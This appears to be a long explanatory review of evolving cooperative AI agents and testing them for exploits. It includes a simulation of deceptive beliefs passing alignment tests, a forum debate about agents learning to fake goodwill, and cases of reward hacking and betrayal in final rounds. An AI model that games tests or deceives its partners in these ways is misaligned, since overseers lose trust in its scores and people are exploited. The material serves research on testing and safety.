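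The way the agents learn may explain this. After each move, an agent shifts its estimate for that move a quarter of the way towards the latest result. Suppose two agents have been defecting for a long time and then, by chance, both cooperate once. Cooperation will look at least as good as defection from then on if

¾*u*(0) + ¼*u*(3) ≥ *u*(1).

The raw payoffs fail this condition, because 0.75 is less than 1. The evolved utilities meet it, because −3.7 is more than −7.8. Moriyama and colleagues suggest that this is why cooperation could occur without a preference for it. It can't be the whole explanation, since most genomes in most runs met the condition whether or not cooperation had become common.

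The winner's cooperation seems to depend on having partners that also learn. With a partner that always cooperated, it should eventually learn to defect, because defecting would give it 15.6 and cooperating only 15.1. Even the genomes that preferred mutual cooperation were not fully partner-valuers, because their utility depended only on their own payoff. Their utility for earning 5 points would have been just as low if the partner had also earned 5.

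#### Caring about other players' apples

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave agents an inner reward that depended on the other players. They used two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from a water supply, and clearing waste earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks them as fast as possible ends up with fewer.

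A small neural network calculated each agent's inner reward from the recent earnings of all five players. The influence of past earnings fell by 2.5% a step, so it halved about every 27 steps in a 1,000-step game. The agent learned from the sum of this inner reward and its own earnings. The researchers used population-based training with 50 agents, which mutated the weights of the reward networks along with other settings.

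They varied who played with whom and how they scored the reward networks.

| Reward networks | Grouping of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total reward of 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | The same |
| One per agent, scored on that agent's earnings | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, scored on that agent's earnings | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high in both games |
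| One shared by all five players, scored on the group's earnings | Random | About as high |

The third row shows what a designer would get from the most obvious method. An agent that enjoys seeing others earn apples spends time cleaning, while its selfish neighbours pick the apples and leave more copies of themselves. If cooperators play only with one another, the benefits of cleaning go to other agents that clean. Another solution is a shared network, which gives all five players in a game the same inner reward. No selfish variant can then exploit the others, and a network spreads only if the whole group does well with it. This is group selection, as in the study by Ladley and colleagues, but it acts on what the agents find rewarding, while their behaviour still competes individually.

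The evolved weights differed between the games. Wang and colleagues conclude that in Cleanup it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which comes close to a partner-valuer. In Harvest, the two main weights were large and had opposite signs. The researchers think a more complicated reward may have been necessary there to stop other agents from taking too many apples. Evolution produced a regard for others that suited each game, so an agent evolved in Cleanup might be a poor partner in Harvest.

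The experiment also gave the agents an exact record of what all the others had earned. No such record exists for a person's welfare. An agent that judged welfare by smiles or typed thanks could earn inner reward by eliciting more of them, and the regard for others that evolved in Cleanup would not prevent this.

#### Capture the flag, with people on the team

In capture the flag, two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play this video game in teams of two, with a new map for every five-minute match. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result per match gives too little information about thousands of moves. Each agent therefore had inner rewards for 13 kinds of event, such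 as capturing a flag. The agents learned from these rewards, while the evolutionary training selected for the probability of winning and sometimes raised or lowered an inherited reward by 20%.

The inner rewards changed as the agents improved. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent (which sends that player back to base) and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Halfway through training, the agents often followed their teammates around, but by the end they had mostly stopped.

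The researchers then held a tournament with 40 experienced players of such games, who played with and against both agents and other people. The players weren't told which were which and couldn't talk to each other. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than teams of two people. The only people who beat a pair of agents had an agent on their own team, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag*, their summary of the final study, that the participants surveyed rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

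This is good evidence that evolved inner rewards can produce useful teammates for people, but we can learn little from it about whether the agents valued those people. Teammates win or lose together, so, as in Overcooked, neither could gain by letting the other down. The participants may also have been rating skill, since a teammate who captures more flags is easy to appreciate. Helpful play can also look unfriendly. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the agents found and exploited a bug that gave a player a burst of speed when a teammate shot them in the back. Jaderberg declined to define teamwork, telling the *New York Times*, "How you define teamwork is not something I want to tackle," according to Futurism.

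We can't tell what such an agent pursues from its inner rewards, either. The rewards shape a neural network during training, and that network then plays the game. The network might pursue the 13 events, or winning, or nothing at all if it is a large collection of habits. The three possibilities that applied to fitness therefore also apply to the inner reward.

Two professional games testers found some of the habits. They played together against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map, mapped the agents' preferred routes, and coordinated their own moves to avoid them. After six hours they were winning consistently. When the map changed with every match, they won only 25% of the time. An agent's routes can be very good for winning on average and still be predictable enough for a person to exploit.

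### An aim written by hand

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), started from the other end. They wrote the agent's aim themselves and used evolution only to test whether agents with that aim would spread. The agent, called the Bayesian Reciprocator, has the following utility with a single partner:

*U* = own payoff + *B* × partner's payoff,

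where *B* is the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the partner has the same kind of utility function. The agent values a partner fully if it is certain that they are alike, and not at all if it is certain that they aren't.

It estimates *B* from what the partner does. The estimate starts at 50%, with the rest divided among other types, such as selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everybody's equally. Suppose these are the only other types, giving costs 1 point and brings the partner 3, and 5% of moves are mistakes. Giving is then worth −1 + 3*B*, so the agent gives if *B* is above one third. Bayes' rule produces these values after a single move by the partner:

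| Partner's first move | *B* | Value of giving |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 50% | +0.5 |
| Gives | 66% | +1.0 |
| Keeps | 9% | −0.7 |

Later moves are harder to interpret, because a partner may keep out of selfishness or as a fair reply to somebody who kept first. The agent therefore also estimates what the partner believes about it. If a partner refuses to give after the agent has refused, the agent still treats that partner as a possible reciprocator. Tit for tat can't make this distinction, because it responds only to the partner's last move.

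In simulations where successful strategies spread, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted established strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. It also sustained cooperation across a series in which every game had different payoffs and choices, so a table of replies would be useless. Its aim is written as a formula, so nobody has to infer it from how the agent has played.

The formula also shows whom the agent would treat badly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator", because it values only players it takes to be like itself. Somebody who keeps giving after the agent has refused looks like an altruist, and altruists are a different type. As the agent becomes surer of this, *B* falls towards zero and it stops giving. An unconditionally kind person could therefore end up worse off with it than a person who hits back. (In the simulations the agent identified selfish players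 quickly but found it harder to tell altruists from its own kind, which would protect kind people for a while.)

The researchers intend the comparison to cover only how a player values others, not tastes in food or humour. But people don't fit neatly into three types, and the agent could misjudge someone from the first move if its list doesn't include that person's way of valuing others.

### When the test signal and the true value are only correlated

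A designer who can't see an agent's aims has to select agents by some sign of them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies what happens when that sign is imperfect. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, a *signal* for how good it looks in an alignment test and a *value* for how much good it does in the world. A model's test score is the average signal of the beliefs that the questions activate, and models with higher scores leave more descendants, regardless of their beliefs' value.

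A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value negative. It doesn't have to involve any intention to deceive. If signal and value follow a normal distribution around zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

¼ − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This is 25% if the two are unrelated, about 10% at a correlation of 0.8, and zero only if the correlation is perfect.

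Selection removes beliefs with bad signals, whether or not they are harmful, so harmful beliefs with good signals can become a larger share of those that remain. Their share rose from 25% to about 35% at zero correlation and stayed at zero with a perfect correlation. The average value of the models ended at −0.03 at zero correlation and 0.40 with a perfect correlation. The final test scores were almost the same at every correlation, between 0.39 and 0.43, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told a population of beneficial models from one that did no good on average.

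In a second version, beliefs came from three clusters: benign ones with high signals, harmful ones with equally high signals, and neutral ones with low signals. When the harmful cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection could push out the neutral beliefs but could not separate the other two clusters. This rise probably overstates the effect, because the neutral cluster lies close to zero value and some of its beliefs would also have counted as deceptive at the start.

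Adding mutation made the scores much better without making the models any better. Under strong selection, letting beliefs mutate raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. The average value was slightly negative and fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as selection became stronger.

Eicher then tried several remedies:

- Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not raise the scores significantly, and it lowered the average value by 0.060.
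- Improving the correlation between signal and value over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered the scores. The gain in value was borderline.
- Doing both, with mutation, reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised the value by 0.122, while the scores stayed level.

Only the combination of all three remedies did well on every measure. The study did not test them in pairs, so it can't show whether all three were necessary. It also treats beliefs as separate items with fixed values, which real models' dispositions surely aren't, and its exact percentages shouldn't be applied to actual systems. The basic argument doesn't depend on those percentages. If two dispositions look equally good in a test, selecting harder on that test cannot favour the better one.

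### A proposal to evolve morality

The forum post *Half-baked alignment idea* proposes a simulated society in which regard for others is the winning strategy. Its author would use reinforcement learning to train agents of very different intelligence together, so that almost every agent could expect to meet a smarter one. Food would be plentiful, but agents would have to cooperate to get it, and several weak agents could overpower a strong one. The author hopes agents would learn to respect weaker beings because they want stronger ones to respect them. A superintelligent system trained this way might then treat people as it would want an even more intelligent being to treat it.

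One commenter objected that an agent that keeps learning after training will notice if it can do well in the real world without cooperating with people. The author replied that the simulation would train only a "conscience", which would stay fixed and set the goals for a separate, smarter "brain" that keeps learning. The commenter accepted that this would deal with the objection, but doubted that a conscience trained in a simulated world would set sensible goals in the real one.

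That doubt seems justified, because freezing the conscience preserves whatever training produced. The result could be an agent that values its partners, one that follows a rule or one that seeks a high score. A frozen rule such as "cooperate with anyone who might have stronger friends" would stop protecting people once they had no stronger friends, even though the rule had not changed.

The same commenter argued that agents would learn to appear good. In the real world, an agent can look cooperative while putting in little effort, or deceive everyone who has time to watch it. If the others learn to detect one deception, selection favours a subtler one, and the result may be a society of skilled deceivers who suspect everybody. Another version of this worry is that agents would generally play tit for tat but defect against those too stupid to do anything about it.

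The author agreed that such an arms race would occur, as it does among humans, but thought that agents could escape it. The author argued that real altruism is "computationally hard to fake", so having some of it can take less computation than faking it. The simulation would strengthen this advantage with high rewards for cooperation and little competition for resources. The commenter replied that the agents might later face low rewards for cooperation and fierce competition, returning to the objection about changed conditions.

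The experiments by Wang and colleagues are relevant to this dispute, although they did not test the proposal. They support the author in one respect, because regard for others did evolve when cooperators played together. But the program grouped agents by its own count of how much each had cleaned, which no agent could fake by looking busy. With random grouping and individual fitness, regard for others brought little or no benefit. The author and the commenter disagree about whether altruism wins when agents have to judge each other by signs that can be faked, and the experiments do not answer that question.

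The discussion also covered an exploit in which an agent could build a swarm of simple AIs that always side with it and vote out its opponents. The author called a version of this a legitimate problem and compared it to a politician bringing in new voters at the expense of existing citizens, but had no firm answer.

After reading the comments, the author decided that the simulation had to favour humans explicitly. Some agents would be "copyable" and could return after death, as an AI might. Others, representing people, would not be copyable, and every agent would lose points whenever one of the non-copyable agents was harmed. This protects people more directly, but the designer writes the penalty, so the morality no longer emerges from the agents' dealings with one another. The penalty also relies on the simulation labelling each agent as copyable or not. Outside the simulation, an agent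 would have to work out for itself who counts as a person and what counts as harm.

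## How to test an evolved agent and correct the environment

An evolved agent's winning score is usually too high, even if the agent has exploited nothing. The agent won partly by skill and partly by luck, and the luck won't carry over to its next games.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each one's average score contains a random error with standard deviation *s*. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5*s* on average, so the winner's score is too high by about that much. If a candidate's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 20 points, then *s* is 20/√*n* after *n* games. The winner's score is therefore about 25 points too high after 4 games each (*s* = 10), and about 5 points too high after 100 games each (*s* = 2).

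Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better, which involves the same kind of selection. If the candidates' true quality has standard deviation *t*, and both quality and error follow a normal distribution, luck accounts for a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate. With *t* = 5 and 100 candidates, this gives:

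| Games per candidate | Winner's apparent lead | Genuine part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 22 |
| 100 | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The longer trial produces a better winner, though with a smaller lead, and requires 10,000 games a generation instead of 400. The designer can finish a search with fewer games by playing 4 with every candidate, 100 more with the top ten, and another 100 with the one chosen, for a total of 1,500. Only the last 100 games give an unbiased score, because the designer didn't use them to select a candidate.

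Rescoring is less clearly useful during the search itself. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) analysed simple search algorithms and found that they coped much better with noise if they did not rescore parents in every round. A parent with a wrongly high score is usually close to a genome whose true score is that high, so the search can soon correct the error. Rescoring adds the risk that a good parent gets a low score by chance and loses its place to a worse child.

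### Seven checks

Testing an agent in fresh games corrects for luck, but an exploit that works every time will work there too. To detect such an exploit, other checks have to change something the agent may depend on.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh games with the same partners | A lucky score | Exploits that work every time |
| Held-out partners | Habits that suit only the training partners | Flaws that both sets of partners share |
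| A different number of rounds | Counting towards a known end | Betrayal that depends on some other cue |
| Added mistakes | Cooperation that a single slip destroys | Deliberate betrayal |
| Hostile partners | Missing defences | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Inspection of the genome | Replies that never came up in play | Anything in a genome too complicated to read |
| Trials with people | Performance with the intended partners | Rare failures, and betrayals people can't see |

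#### Fresh games and held-out partners

The rarer a failure is, the more fresh games it takes to detect it reliably. If an agent keeps all the money in one game out of 100, there is a 37% chance that it won't do so in any of 100 fresh games. With about 300 games, that chance falls to 5%.

Held-out partners are useful only if they differ from the training partners in ways that affect the agent's performance. In Overcooked, testing the self-play agents with more copies of themselves would not have shown how badly they did with human-like partners. A designer who writes twenty investors and sets five aside may have given all twenty the same flaw, such as never stopping after a poor return. It's safer to have somebody else write the held-out partners, or to fit them to records from different people.

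#### Changing the length of the game

In the ten-round trust game used to compare fitness criteria, agent B always returned exactly what the human had sent, and agent D did the same until round 10, when it kept everything. The table shows what both agents earn, unchanged, in shorter or longer games with the same human.

| Rounds | B's total | D's total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 190 | 200 |
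| 12 | 230 | 200 |

In a twelve-round game, D loses the trade in rounds 11 and 12 because of its betrayal in round 10. An eight-round game doesn't separate the agents, so a designer who tests only games that short would miss the problem.

The same change can correct the environment. Suppose during evolution every round is followed by another with probability *p*, and the agent can't tell which round is the last. Keeping everything earns 30 points now and nothing afterwards. Returning the human's 10 earns 20 now and lets the agent earn at least 30 more if there is another round. Returning the 10 is therefore better if 20 + 30*p* is more than 30, or *p* is above one third.

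Random game lengths remove the reward for counting rounds, but they don't make the agent trustworthy at the end of a game. If the finished agent can read messages and a person writes "last round, thanks for playing", evolution with random lengths hasn't selected for returning anything in that round. If no such message appeared during evolution, the agent's response to one is a matter of chance.

#### Adding mistakes

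B's cooperation is fragile because it returns the smallest amount that keeps the human sending. Suppose one point of the return goes missing in 10% of rounds. The first time this happens, the human gets back less than they sent and stops sending. B's average total over ten rounds falls from 190 to about 120. Agent C returns half of the tripled sum, so the human keeps sending even when a point goes missing, and C still earns 142.5.

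If the designer evolved agents with these mistakes, C would outscore B on own payoff. But C would probably lose to an agent that returned one point more than the human had sent, because that agent would also survive every mistake and would earn 180. Selection favours only as large a safety margin as the mistakes make profitable, so the result depends on how large the designer made them.

#### Hostile partners

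Testing an agent with hostile partners can show that it lacks a defence, as the two thieves did in the Junior High Game. But evolving agents with those same partners may not produce the defence the designer wants, and in that game it produced hoarders.

A hand-written attacker tests only what its author thought of. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) suggests evolving the tests too, with algorithms that search for many different situations instead of a single worst one. It cites earlier work that used this kind of search to find hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and in the software that locks a car's doors. For a trust-game agent, the search could vary when the investor sends money, how much it sends and how it reacts, and keep every kind of investor that the agent treats badly.

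Some of those investors will be irrelevant, so somebody still has to decide which failures matter. For example, an investor that sends 10 points after being robbed nine times in a row makes almost any agent look exploitative, but few people would play like that.

#### Reading the genome

If D's genome lists the share it returns in each round, the designer can see the zero in round 10 without playing a game. A table of replies to 64 recent histories takes only slightly longer to read. The designer can also change one entry at a time and replay all the training games. If a change leaves the score the same, selection did not act on that entry.

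This becomes harder with a sixteen-state machine and nearly impossible with a large neural network, where one behaviour may depend on thousands of weights. Changing one weight at a time still shows which weights affect the score, but not what the network would do in situations that never came up in the games.

#### Trials with people

Any other test partner is a stand-in for people, but trials with people are small. An agent that betrayed nobody in 18 games, the number Skaggs and colleagues played, could still betray its partners in about 15% of games. At that rate, an agent would get through 18 games without a betrayal about once in twenty attempts, assuming the games are independent.

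A trial also has to include unwatched rounds, and the software should record every return, including those the participants never see. Participants should know that their partner is a machine if later users will know, since this can change how people play.

### Two remedies from robotics

Simulated robots are faster and cheaper to use than real ones, but researchers who evolve robot controllers found early on that controllers that work in simulation often fail on real robots. They call this drop in performance the *reality gap*.

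#### Making the simulator's faults unreliable

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulator can be crude as long as controllers can't depend on the parts that are wrong. The designer models a few features of the real world that are enough for the task, and randomly changes everything else in the simulator from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on the randomised parts does well in some trials and badly in others, so its fitness, which is averaged over several trials, is lower than that of a controller that ignores them. The designer also varies the modelled features slightly between trials, so that controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

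The variation has to be between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added extra noise that was always present. Controllers evolved that used the noise, and they failed badly on the real robot, which had less of it.

He tested the method with a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. It moved the robot down one straight corridor, then lifted it out, turned it by 90 degrees and dropped it into the middle of another. The main error was that the simulated wall behind the robot had no gap, as it would in a real maze. When the robot's sensors pointed at that part of the wall, the simulator gave them high readings in some trials, low ones in others and random ones in the rest. It also varied the corridors'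 width and length and how the wheels responded.

One evolved network then ran the real maze 60 times and turned the correct way every time. Twenty of those runs were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In another experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps that flickered at different rates. Controllers that had evolved on the real robot in steady light failed completely when the lamps were on. In Jakobi's simulator, points on the dark walls had a brightness from 0 to 13, points on the white shapes had a brightness of 14 or 15, and the floor and ceiling could have any value. The pattern of variation within those ranges differed from trial to trial. The evolved network succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left.

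These results are strong, though each comes from a single network that Jakobi describes as typical. He admits that the hardest part is recognising which features of a simulator are filler. Too much variation can stop the search from finding anything. In the camera task, the type of network that earlier researchers had used never evolved to be reliable in the new simulator, so he had to replace it.

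#### Selecting for agreement with reality

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux added a second objective to fitness: agreement between simulation and reality. Their program runs a few candidates on the real robot and measures how much each one's behaviour differs from its behaviour in simulation. It uses these measurements to predict the difference for the other candidates. Multi-objective selection then favours candidates that combine high fitness with a small predicted difference. In tests with a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, about ten trials on the real robot were enough to find controllers that worked well.

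The designer doesn't need to know what is wrong with the simulator. If a controller walks by exploiting a fault in the simulated floor, it will behave differently in reality, and similar controllers will then be predicted to transfer poorly too.

#### How far this carries over to simulated people

Jakobi's method extends naturally to a partner model. The designer of a trust game might assume that people reliably send less after a poor return, and treat the size of the first transfer, the number of rounds and how quickly people forgive as incidental details that change from game to game. But reliable behaviour is much harder to identify in people than in a robot, where the designer can measure how a wheel responds to its motor. People may also change their behaviour once they learn how the agent plays.

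The method also fails if all versions of the filler share a feature, because an agent can then rely on that feature. Simulated people may well share features. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The models were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their information at the start, and when the customer-service agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

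On an index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. The tests used customer-service conversations rather than games of trust, and newer models may do better. Still, varying the simulated customers' names, moods and requests would not have removed their shared patience, and an agent could evolve to depend on it.

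Selecting for agreement could detect an agent that depends on patient partners, since it would do worse with people than in simulation. The difficulty is that this takes many games, because people differ more than a robot's repeated movements, which are fairly consistent. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points from game to game, it takes 64 games to estimate one candidate's average with a standard error of 2.5 points. Ten candidates would need 640 games, or about 107 hours at ten minutes each. That is a lot for a small study but far less than evolving the agents with people from the start would take.

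An agent's behaviour can also agree almost perfectly with the simulation and still be bad. Agent A, which never returns anything, earns 15 points from the simulated investor and would earn about the same from any person who stops after one loss. The second objective removes agents whose success depends on errors in the partner model, but not agents that exploit a weakness real people share.

### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

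Google now gives practical advice on some of these problems to users of AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs with a language model. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reported in July that any Google Cloud customer could use it. Customers write the scoring program and run it on their own computers, so they are responsible for most of its loopholes.

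Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated help page, lists three risks:

- If fitness is a weighted sum of several scores, the search may raise one of them and ignore the rest. Google Cloud advises lowering that score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.
- If breaking a constraint only costs points, the search may find that breaking it pays. The advice is to raise the penalty substantially and, if that fails, to state in the problem description that such solutions are invalid.
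- The search may find inputs that make the scoring program return a falsely high score, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. Google Cloud recommends fixing the random numbers used in scoring and checking winners on held-out data afterwards.

The second risk appears in the trust game, where D earns 200 points and B earns 190. If an agent loses 5 points for every return smaller than the amount sent, D still wins with 195. With a penalty of 20, D drops to 180 and B wins. The right penalty depends on how much an agent can gain by betrayal, which the designer may not know in advance.

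Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a stricter rule. An answer must be correct to get a normal score, so a wrong one fails however fast or efficient it is. The page calls this the primary defence against gaming the measure. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests giving programs that fail validation a score such as −10,000, so that AlphaEvolve ignores them. In the trust game, this rule would fail any agent that ever returned less than it had been sent, including D. Scoring the remaining agents by their own payoff would then select B, which leaves the human no better off than if they had kept their money.

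The help page on reward hacking also recommends five technical checks:

- Scan each program for commands that could reach the operating system or inspect other code.
- Confirm that the program has changed only in the part that is supposed to evolve.
- Run it twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious if it finishes within microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer.
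- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see.

The first check might well have stopped the program that deleted its target files. The third check targets programs that gain from randomness, but a cooperative agent may have a good reason to be random. For example, a strategy that forgives one defection in three would fail that check.

Fixed random numbers make scores repeatable and give all candidates the same conditions, but they also create the kind of constant feature that Jakobi's controllers learned to exploit. A designer could use the same random numbers for every candidate in one generation and new ones in the next. This would keep comparisons within a generation fair and avoid a permanent pattern.

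The five technical checks protect the scoring program from manipulation. D would pass all five because it earns its 200 points within the rules of the game.

### Patches and reused tests

Lehman's 2019 paper was an early attempt to connect such problems in evolutionary computation with research on AI safety. He examined how five problems that other researchers had described for machine learning in general arise in evolution: harmful side effects, exploited rewards, scarce human feedback, dangerous exploration and unfamiliar situations. He observed that experiments in evolutionary robotics often tested a controller only in the situations it had evolved in.

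His proposals included held-out test environments, mazes with deep holes that a robot must learn to avoid, and tasks whose conditions change as evolution proceeds. He also suggested running evolutionary algorithms on existing grid worlds for AI safety, which Nilsen did two years later. Much of the agenda was a call for benchmarks, because researchers had usually built their experiments so that nothing could go badly wrong.

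According to Lehman, when researchers notice an exploit, they normally change the fitness function to prevent it and run the search again, which may turn up a different exploit. Krcah's search for jumping creatures first produced tall towers and then, after such a change, toppling poles. A successful patch closes one route to a high score but gives little indication of how many remain. The search usually finds the easiest ones first, so later exploits may be harder to notice.

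Repeated testing causes a related problem. Suppose a designer runs the whole search twenty times and keeps the agent that scores highest with the held-out partners. If the twenty agents are equally good, the highest score will be about 1.9*s* too high, for the same reason as before. Choosing by held-out score is a second round of selection. Playing more games would reduce the effect of luck, but if one of the held-out partners has a flaw, the designer will still tend to pick an agent that exploits it.

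To measure the effect of reusing questions, Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds and scored every rewrite on the same small set. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably lead to better final results than keeping any rewrite that scored higher.

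They recommend scoring the first and latest versions on questions not used for selection. With 64 such questions, the reported improvement was right on average, though individual estimates were off by about 6 points. Their loops compared only four rewrites at a time, so the exact figures won't apply to a genetic algorithm with a hundred candidates.

For a cooperative agent, the equivalent would be a group of partners, preferably people, whom the designer reserves for one final test. If the agent fails and the designer changes the environment in response, the test result has influenced the next search, so the agent from that search needs to be tested with a new group.
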